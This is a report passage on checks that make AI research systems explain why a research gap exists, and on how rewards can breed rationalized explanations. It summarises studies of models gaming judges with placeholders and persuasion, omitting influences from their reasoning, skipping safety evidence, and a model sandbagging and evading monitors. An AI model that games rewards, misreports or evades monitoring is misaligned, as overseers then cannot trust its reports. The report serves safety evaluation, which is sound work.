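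A check on the stated reason may not improve with use for every kind of reason. If the system mistakes an easy problem for a hard one, somebody eventually solves it, and the developer can adjust the check. But if it wrongly labels a harmless idea as hazardous, nobody runs the experiment, and the error stays hidden. The check will therefore tend to improve on the reasons where mistakes do little harm. Developers should report its accuracy for each reason separately, since hundreds of correct answers about neglect and difficulty could hide poor performance on hazard.

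### Expert labels and their disagreement

The obvious way to get labels for hazard is to ask specialists why a gap is open, and this could help with the other reasons too. The literature search found no published collection of research gaps with reasons labelled independently by several experts, so how much experts would agree is unknown.

Related evidence suggests that experts would often disagree. Bloom calls his selection of hard problems "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expects that every mathematician interested in the subject would choose differently. Pairs of conference reviewers agreed only 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. Judgments may also depend on the experts' specialties. In the Gemini study, most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not specialists in the relevant area, and the number of useful solutions fell again when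 the team consulted outside specialists.

Simple agreement rates can look impressive when one label is rare. Suppose two experts each call 5% of gaps hazardous, choosing them completely at random. They will still agree on 90.5% of gaps, because both usually answer "not hazardous". Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

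If the two experts agree on 93% of gaps, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa that low would make the experts' answers a weak basis for judging a system's explanations.

Labels would be more useful if each expert gave a separate probability for every reason, since a gap can have more than one. Experts should give these probabilities before reading the system's explanation, so that it doesn't sway them. Where they disagree, averaging their answers or taking a majority would lose information. If one of five virologists sees a serious danger that the others missed, the assessor should ask that person to explain it.

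### Back-tests and planted gaps

A back-test avoids some of this disagreement by checking explanations against later events. The back-test of availability scores described earlier checked which ideas researchers went on to publish, but not why the gaps had been open. A developer could test the reasons by freezing a system's knowledge at a past date, having it explain a set of gaps, and comparing each explanation with what happened next. A quick solution with old methods would be evidence for neglect, a solution that followed a new instrument would be evidence for difficulty, and a public warning from people in the field would be evidence for hazard.

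To freeze what a system knows, Yao and colleagues built one version of their test in which agents could search only material that was public before January 6, 2026. They checked each search result against the version of the page that existed then. For each model, they also excluded problems that might have appeared in its training data or that another model from the same developer had helped to solve. This left 30 of the 40 problems for an Anthropic model and 15 for an OpenAI model.

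Such precautions matter because a system that explained past gaps with live web access could look up the answer. When the agents could use the live web, 167 of their 181 successes came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. No agent solved Erdős problem #152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts with it succeeded, each after opening the problem's web page or discussion thread, which linked to the proof.

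The larger weakness is that back-tests can use only gaps with known outcomes. If everyone rightly avoids a dangerous experiment, nothing may ever happen to confirm that they were right. Back-tests will therefore include too many gaps that were neglected or temporarily difficult, and too few that were hazardous.

Planted gaps would give the experimenter more control. The experimenter would withhold selected papers from the collection a system can search, and so would know the correct explanation in advance. This is a suggestion, and none of the sources found has run such a test. Yao and colleagues came closest, withholding solutions but never asking the agents why a problem had been open. In a related test, described in *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked questions that their collection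 of 378 documents on particle detectors could not answer, to see whether a system would decline to answer.

A test with planted gaps might include these cases:

| What the experimenter withholds | What stays in the collection | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper that answers the question | Related papers with no sign of an obstacle | "Cannot tell", or a suspected false gap |
| Most reports that a method failed | One sound report of the failure | Difficulty |
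| News coverage of a ban | The text of the rule | Prohibition |
| A public warning | Earlier remarks by researchers who held back | Possible hazard, and referral to a person |

The experimenter could rerun the last three cases with the remaining evidence removed. The system should then become less certain or answer "cannot tell". If it gives the same reason with the same confidence, the evidence it cited made no difference to the answer.

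Neglect is missing from the table because nobody can plant it. Withholding the papers on a well-studied subject only makes the subject look neglected. Planted gaps could therefore measure how often a system wrongly claims neglect, but not how often it claims neglect correctly. They would also be easier than many real gaps, because they would test only whether a system can find a reason that somebody wrote down. Withheld papers are also not fully hidden, since other papers cite them and a model may remember them from training.

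### How a fairly accurate check behaves at scale

Suppose these tests show that a check is right 90% of the time on both hazardous and harmless gaps. Even so, most of its warnings will be wrong if hazardous gaps are rare.

If 10 of 1,000 gaps are hazardous, the check flags 9 of them. It also flags 10% of the 990 harmless gaps, which is 99. Only 9 of the 108 flagged gaps, or about 8%, are therefore hazardous. This percentage depends heavily on how common hazardous gaps are in the field.

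| Hazardous gaps per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Hazardous share of flagged gaps | Hazardous share of cleared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% | 1.2% |

The Gemini study is a real case of the same effect. Aletheia's verifier had to pick out rare good answers from 700. It passed 200 that people could grade, and only 13 of those (6.5%) correctly solved the intended problem. The study reports no grades for the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so the number of good ones it missed is unknown.

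A check can be useful even if most of its warnings are wrong. In the example with 10 hazardous gaps, reviewers would look at 108 ideas instead of 1,000 and still see 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, an idea is worth reviewing if its probability of being dangerous or forbidden exceeds 0.5%, and only the flagged ideas meet that threshold. In a field with 100 hazardous gaps per 1,000, however, even the ideas that the check clears have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so reviewers should see every idea and the check saves no work.

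Automatically rejecting every flagged idea would be a worse use of the warnings, since it would block 99 harmless ideas to stop 9 hazardous ones. Running a second check on the flagged ideas would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same accuracy, it would leave about 8 hazardous ideas and 10 harmless ones flagged, but the number of hazardous ideas missed would rise from 1 to 1.9. Two judge models trained on similar text are unlikely to make independent errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

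Overall accuracy is a particularly misleading way to report these results. With 10 hazardous gaps in 1,000, the check is right about 90% of the time, while a program that calls every gap harmless is right 99% of the time but catches none of the hazardous ones. A balanced test set can make the check look more reliable than it would be in use. On 500 hazardous and 500 harmless gaps, 90% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 8% in the field where the developer means to use it.

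A random sample of real gaps has the right proportions but contains very few hazardous cases. If a sample of 1,000 includes 10 hazardous cases and a check catches 9 of them, the check's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Experts would have to label about 10,000 gaps to find 100 hazardous cases. It would be more practical to measure misses on a collection of known hazardous cases and false alarms on a separate random sample, then combine the two rates with an estimate of how common hazardous gaps are in each field.

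## Whether the requirement produces rationalized explanations

A check that judges explanations of research gaps correctly 90% of the time in testing may do worse in use, because nobody tuned the test explanations to pass it. Once part of the novelty reward depends on the explanation, a system that drafts many explanations, or trains on the results, will tend to produce more of the kind that passes.

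Suppose a pipeline proposes a new catalyst and claims that nobody has considered it, when in fact three laboratories tried it and gave up. The false account could have come about in different ways:

- **Honest error.** The system searched properly and found nothing, because the laboratories never published.
- **Rationalized explanation.** The system had already settled on the catalyst, then wrote an account to support the choice.
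- **Selection by reward.** The system drafted several accounts, or trained on thousands, and the reward favoured those that claimed neglect. Nobody has to intend a deception for this to happen.

*Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling the behaviour of individual users, explains that rationalization is a poor guide to causes because many explanations fit the same action. Someone who orders orange juice may be thirsty or may like orange juice, but only the second explains why they didn't order water.

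An explanation of why a research gap exists is about other people's decisions, so it can be true even if the system writes it after choosing the gap. A system that attributes every gap to neglect will be right whenever neglect is the cause, but its explanations are useless because they would be the same whatever the facts were.

### The incentive in the weights

With the weights used earlier, an idea with a raw novelty of 9 earns 9 points if the assessor accepts neglect as the reason for the gap, 3.6 if it accepts difficulty, and nothing if it accepts hazard. Suppose the assessor is a judge model that accepts every true explanation and 10% of false claims of neglect. A rejected explanation earns nothing.

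| True reason for the gap | Honest account | False claim of neglect, one attempt | False claim of neglect, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 3.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Hazard | 0 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The last column assumes that the attempts are independent, so the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A system does better by admitting difficulty if it has only one attempt, but by making the false claim if it has five or more. For a hazardous idea, the false claim does better than the honest account even with one attempt.

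Repeated attempts also make the judge's approval less informative. If there is a 50% chance that a gap exists because of neglect, a claim of neglect that passes on its only attempt is true 91% of the time. That falls to 61% if the system may try up to ten times.

A developer could penalize rejected claims. In this example, if each rejection deducts more than 1 point, false claims about a hazardous idea lose the system points on average, however often it tries. But a system with access to a model similar to the judge could test its drafts privately and submit only the best. The developer could also give some reward for an honest report of hazard, but that would reward the system for coming up with dangerous ideas.

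Ten drafts from one model share many flaws and may all fail together, in which case 65% is too high. Training raises the chance that a false explanation passes, because the model learns from each rejection. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained language models on school mathematics using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Requiring approval from judges of three model families still let through 55% of the errors, whereas three independent judges that each accepted 10% of false claims would together accept only 0.1%.

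The models in this experiment had their reasoning suppressed, which helps explain why so few answers were right. As Zhou points out, the difference between the pass rate and the accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less opportunity to exploit its judge. Nobody knows how often a current system would be right about why a gap exists.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate scientific ideas. A judge that could see the abstract of a real paper rewarded the model when its idea matched the abstract. The model learned to submit a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge then filled in the missing idea, found that its own version matched the abstract and rewarded the model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from across machine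 learning, in which systems met the literal terms of a task but not its purpose.

### What models leave out of their explanations

Researchers have studied for several years whether models report what influenced their answers. None of the studies below asked a model why a research gap exists, so their findings apply to such explanations only by analogy.

The best-known test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) traces this test to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that a hint could change a model's answer without being mentioned. A 2025 Anthropic study reported the same omission in models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models even denied seeing a hint they had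 used.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models. They recorded a model's answer to a question, then asked again with a hint that pointed to a different answer. The hint was a line of metadata, black squares marking the option, or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. For every combination of model, dataset and hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the switches.

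They don't conclude that the reasoning was a sham, because any short explanation leaves things out. When they drew 16 explanations per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped with the metadata or the black squares. They also found that part of a hint's influence could pass through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. An assessor therefore can't treat an unmentioned influence as proof of bad faith, or assume that the reward had no influence on a gap account that doesn't mention it.

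People also leave things out of their explanations. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgments and offer plausible ones instead. In one of their studies, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A scientist could rationalize a research gap just as easily, but would not write thousands of explanations for the same judge and learn from every score.

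### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Hint tests infer what happened inside a model from its answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, instead used the internal activity of five small models to predict their final answers to two-option questions on subjects such as sports and social norms. They measured this activity just before each model began to write its reasoning. Given one question that the model would answer "yes" and one that it would answer "no", the method told them apart more than 90% of the time on most tasks. On logic puzzles, where the models gained most from reasoning, the figure was 69–88%.

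The researchers then pushed this internal activity towards the wrong answer. The models often switched their answers, and some invented facts to support the new one. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The intervention is artificial, and the models are far smaller than those in current pipelines. But the experiment shows that a model can write a fluent justification for an answer that something else determined.

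Requiring an AI scientist system to explain why a research gap exists risks producing rationalized explanations, because the pipeline requests the explanation only after finding an idea and scoring its novelty. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring the explanation before the system receives the novelty score.

Explanations and ratings can also diverge when models score novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that judge models' rationales often agree with human reasoning, while their final ratings drift towards the middle of the scale. A method that estimated the rating from the model's internal activity and based the final response on that estimate performed 22.3% better than strong alternatives. This method requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't usually give to outsiders.

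### When training supplies a motive

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens when a model's training conflicts with its instructions. They used reinforcement learning to give an 8-billion-parameter model a preference, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, and then instructed it to follow the opposite principle. They did this in five settings, including one where they trained the model to comply with harmful requests.

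As training progressed, the models increasingly ignored the instructions and reinterpreted them to justify doing so. One model's reasoning was that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would lead to change. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion that the reasoner already wants. Training the models to prefer certain answers was enough to produce it, without rewarding any particular content in the reasoning.

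The researchers also used the original, untrained model as a monitor to check whether each answer followed the instructions. In a growing number of cases, it detected a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, and they doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on data that contradicts its own rules.

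A gap-provenance check would nevertheless create a similar conflict, because a developer would train a model to find ideas with high novelty scores, then ask it whether those ideas are dangerous. A test of faithfulness might not detect the problem because, as Howe and Carroll point out, a model can accurately report reasoning that was slanted from the start.

### Evidence that models choose not to look for

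An explanation can also mislead because the system never searched for evidence that would contradict it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models a choice between deploying a product immediately and inspecting safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. The 900 scenarios varied the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspection and how the evidence was presented.

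In a separate test on 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when there was no penalty for doing so. With a 60-point penalty, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. This suggests that if a pipeline deducts searches from its system's computing budget or reward, the system could give accounts that mention no obstacle because it didn't look for one.

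Tafveez found that the models' stated reasons were a poor guide to what drove their decisions. Nearly all of the stated reasons weighed expected gains against expected losses. To test them, Tafveez changed one detail at a time in scenarios where the change was likely to matter. Raising the stated probability of a problem to 70% changed Sonnet 4.6's decision in only 30% of cases, but more than 90% of its new explanations mentioned the probability. Replacing scattered background records with a named report changed 48–80% of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of explanations mentioned the report.

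These percentages come from cases chosen to be sensitive, so they don't describe ordinary behaviour. A changed number is also easier to mention than a changed presentation. Still, the pattern suggests that a system's account of a research gap could cite statistics on the topic's neglect even if those statistics had little effect on its conclusion.

One way to catch such mismatches is to read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

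When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests of this kind, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall. These results mean that a developer shouldn't rely on Astra's written reasoning to reveal whether it invented an explanation for a research gap, though they don't imply that it would invent one.

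### Whether a persuasive account misleads a judge

A rationalized explanation earns a reward only if a judge accepts it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. All 14 judge models were susceptible and often gave these solutions higher scores. GPT-4o, the most resistant, raised scores by at most 4.2%. Wording may matter more for explanations of research gaps, because a judge can check a calculation but often has no definite answer to compare with a claim that researchers neglected a question.

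In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whole research papers. Their GPT-5 agent wrote papers about experiments that never took place. It used either one of five tactics or all five together, and these included claiming spectacular improvements and choosing only favourable comparisons. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers, and the team set two acceptance thresholds based on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025.

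The reviewers accepted papers with spectacular claims most often, at 67% under the stricter threshold and 82% under the looser one, while the conference itself accepted about 32% of its submissions. Reviewers often accepted papers even after noticing something wrong. For example, o3 gave acceptance-level scores to a third of the papers with spectacular claims that it flagged for integrity concerns.

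The researchers then asked the reviewers to check for fabrication, using 50 fabricated and 50 genuine papers. The share of papers that drew a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The models were 45% to 67% accurate at telling fabricated papers from genuine ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study didn't include fabricated papers without these tactics, so it can't show how much the tactics helped. The reviewers also couldn't search the literature or run code, whereas an assessor of gap accounts could look up the sources. The most useful lesson for a gap-provenance check is that a warning has to affect the decision. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides it. Likewise, a gap-provenance check could withhold the reward until somebody resolves each objection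 to the account.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such a problem could sustain itself. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to win acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and superficial signs of quality. For authors:

advantage of acceptance-oriented work = α + β × share of reviews that are superficial

Here α is the advantage when every review is careful, and β is how much the advantage changes when every review becomes superficial. If α is −2 and β is 5, acceptance-oriented work has the advantage once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. Such work can also increase reviewers' workload, which gives them more reason to review superficially. The community can then settle into either careful or superficial habits, depending partly on where it started.

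The same could happen to explanations of research gaps if systems produced them faster than people could check them. The numbers here are invented, and Liu and colleagues present their own model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast.

### Having another model write the account

A developer could have a model whose reward doesn't depend on the idea explain the gap. That model would receive the research question and access to the literature, but not the novelty score. The developer could also include ideas that the pipeline had already rejected, so that the model couldn't guess which answer would support the pipeline's decision.

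This should reduce explanations written to defend a choice, but not honest errors, since the writer searches the same incomplete literature. It also fails if the writer's own reward depends on the discounted score, because training would teach the writer to favour neglect as the explanation too. Nobody appears to have tested the arrangement on research gaps.

### Showing the judge the evidence without the argument

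Howe and Carroll's small monitor caught some violations only when it couldn't see the model's reasoning. A judge could therefore examine the sources first, record its own probability for each proposed reason for the gap, and only then read the system's argument. It would have to justify any large change in those probabilities with a fact it had missed.

Zhou provides some support for judging independently. Ordinary judges in that experiment tended to score answers on how plausible they looked, while a "de-anchored" reward kept the false positive rate at zero throughout training. But a judge can often solve a school mathematics problem itself, whereas it would have to repeat much of the search to form an independent view of a research gap.

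Hiding the argument also doesn't stop a system from selecting evidence that favors its case. It could attach six papers that suggest neglect and leave out one that reports a failure. The judge therefore needs the search records and the ability to run its own searches. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of automated research in which hidden flaws were detected with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with records of the work. The extra material helped there, presumably because it documented what the system had done rather than its arguments for the work.

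### Rewarding a critic for refuting the account

A critic could search for failed attempts, warnings and rules that the account omits. Suppose it finds decisive evidence against 60% of the false claims that the judge would have accepted. The acceptance rate for false claims then falls from 10% to 4%, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds falls from 65% to 34%. That is a large reduction, but a limit on attempts is still necessary.

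Salimi and colleagues offer evidence that discussion can improve a judge. They tested versions of their judge on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. When a single model awarded a point, it was right 85% of the time. Adding one analyst raised this to about 91%, and having two analysts debate before a third model decided raised it to 100%.

The perfect result is probably optimistic. The team tried more than 50 prompting strategies and tested each change on the same examples, so the final design may partly fit those examples. The judges could also compare each idea with the abstract of a real paper, but no equivalent reference exists for the true reason behind a research gap.

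If the critic earns points for every rejection, it will learn to attack sound explanations, so it should earn points only for evidence that an assessor can verify. Its objections also need to affect the outcome, unlike those in the question-choosing procedure described earlier, where the critic's advice was optional and never changed the agent's choice.

### Scoring probabilities against later outcomes

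The Brier score, where lower is better, could serve as a reward as well as a test. Suppose a system has to state the probability that existing methods will solve a problem within a year, and it believes the chance is 30%. It would get its lowest expected score by stating 30%.

| Stated probability | Score if someone solves it | Score if nobody does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
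| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The expected score for the last row, for example, is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. The system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns, and exaggeration and excessive caution both make the score worse.

This advantage disappears if the same forecast also determines the reward for the idea. Suppose the system earns 9 points multiplied by its stated probability, minus a penalty multiplied by the Brier score. The most profitable probability to state, up to a maximum of 100%, is then:

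stated probability = true belief + 9 / (2 × penalty)

A system that estimates a 30% probability maximizes its expected reward by stating 80% when the penalty is 9, and 40% when the penalty is 45. A larger penalty shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, so the forecast should come from a separate model rewarded only for accuracy.

Outcomes are also slow to appear, if they appear at all. Scoring only the forecast can even lead a model to stop explaining it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas eventually stopped writing its reasoning and produced only nine tokens (pieces of text) per answer. Its reward recovered to about its earlier level. A developer who wants an explanation that people can check has to require it separately.

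### Keeping accounts out of the training reward

The most direct way to stop training from favouring convenient explanations of a gap is not to train on the explanations at all. The pipeline would use the gap-provenance check only to choose among finished ideas, and developers would give up the discounted score as a training signal. Howe and Carroll cite earlier work showing that penalizing a model for the content of its reasoning can teach it to hide the problem, which is another reason to keep the explanation out of the reward.

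Some pressure to rationalize would remain. A pipeline that drafts ten accounts and submits the best one selects for persuasiveness even without training, so the developer should allow one account per idea and keep every draft. Other training may also encourage rationalization. Howe and Carroll's models learned to distort their instructions although nobody rewarded them for their arguments, and a model trained on raw novelty scores could similarly learn to explain away obstacles. Even so, this remedy takes little effort and removes the strongest source of pressure, so it is a sensible default until somebody tests the alternatives.

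### What a rationalized account is still good for

Supporters of the proposal can reply that an explanation may be useful whatever motive produced it, because without one an assessor has nothing specific to refute. If a system claims that a trial registry lists no failed trials of a drug, an assessor can search the registry. The result doesn't depend on whether the system believed the claim, wrote it to defend an idea or learned that such claims are rewarded.

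This reply is persuasive when claims are specific, but a system under pressure can give vague ones. In Tafveez's experiment, models that found a minor problem could launch with a partial fix. A judge model classified 91% of GPT-5.5's explanations for doing so, and 94% of o3's, as too generic to show that the fix would resolve the problem. These labels are approximate, since the judge agreed with two human annotators only 68% and 81% of the time on explanations of this kind. But the examples Tafveez quotes do promise a "partial mitigation" without describing it. A gap-provenance check should therefore credit a claim only if it names a source, or a search or calculation that somebody can repeat.

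The reply is weakest when a system attributes the gap to neglect. A system can falsely claim neglect just by reporting that it found no obstacle, whereas a false claim of a ban has to cite a rule that an assessor can read. The weights therefore give the largest reward to the claim hardest to refute. Requiring the positive evidence of neglect described earlier would make false claims harder to sustain.

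The benefit also depends on someone checking the explanation. A judge that reads it without checking may do worse than one that sees only the idea, as Howe and Carroll's small monitor did. A developer could measure the effect by running the same pipeline with and without the discount on planted gaps that have known obstacles. If the system blamed neglect more often when that explanation earned a higher reward, the requirement would be producing the false explanations it was meant to catch.
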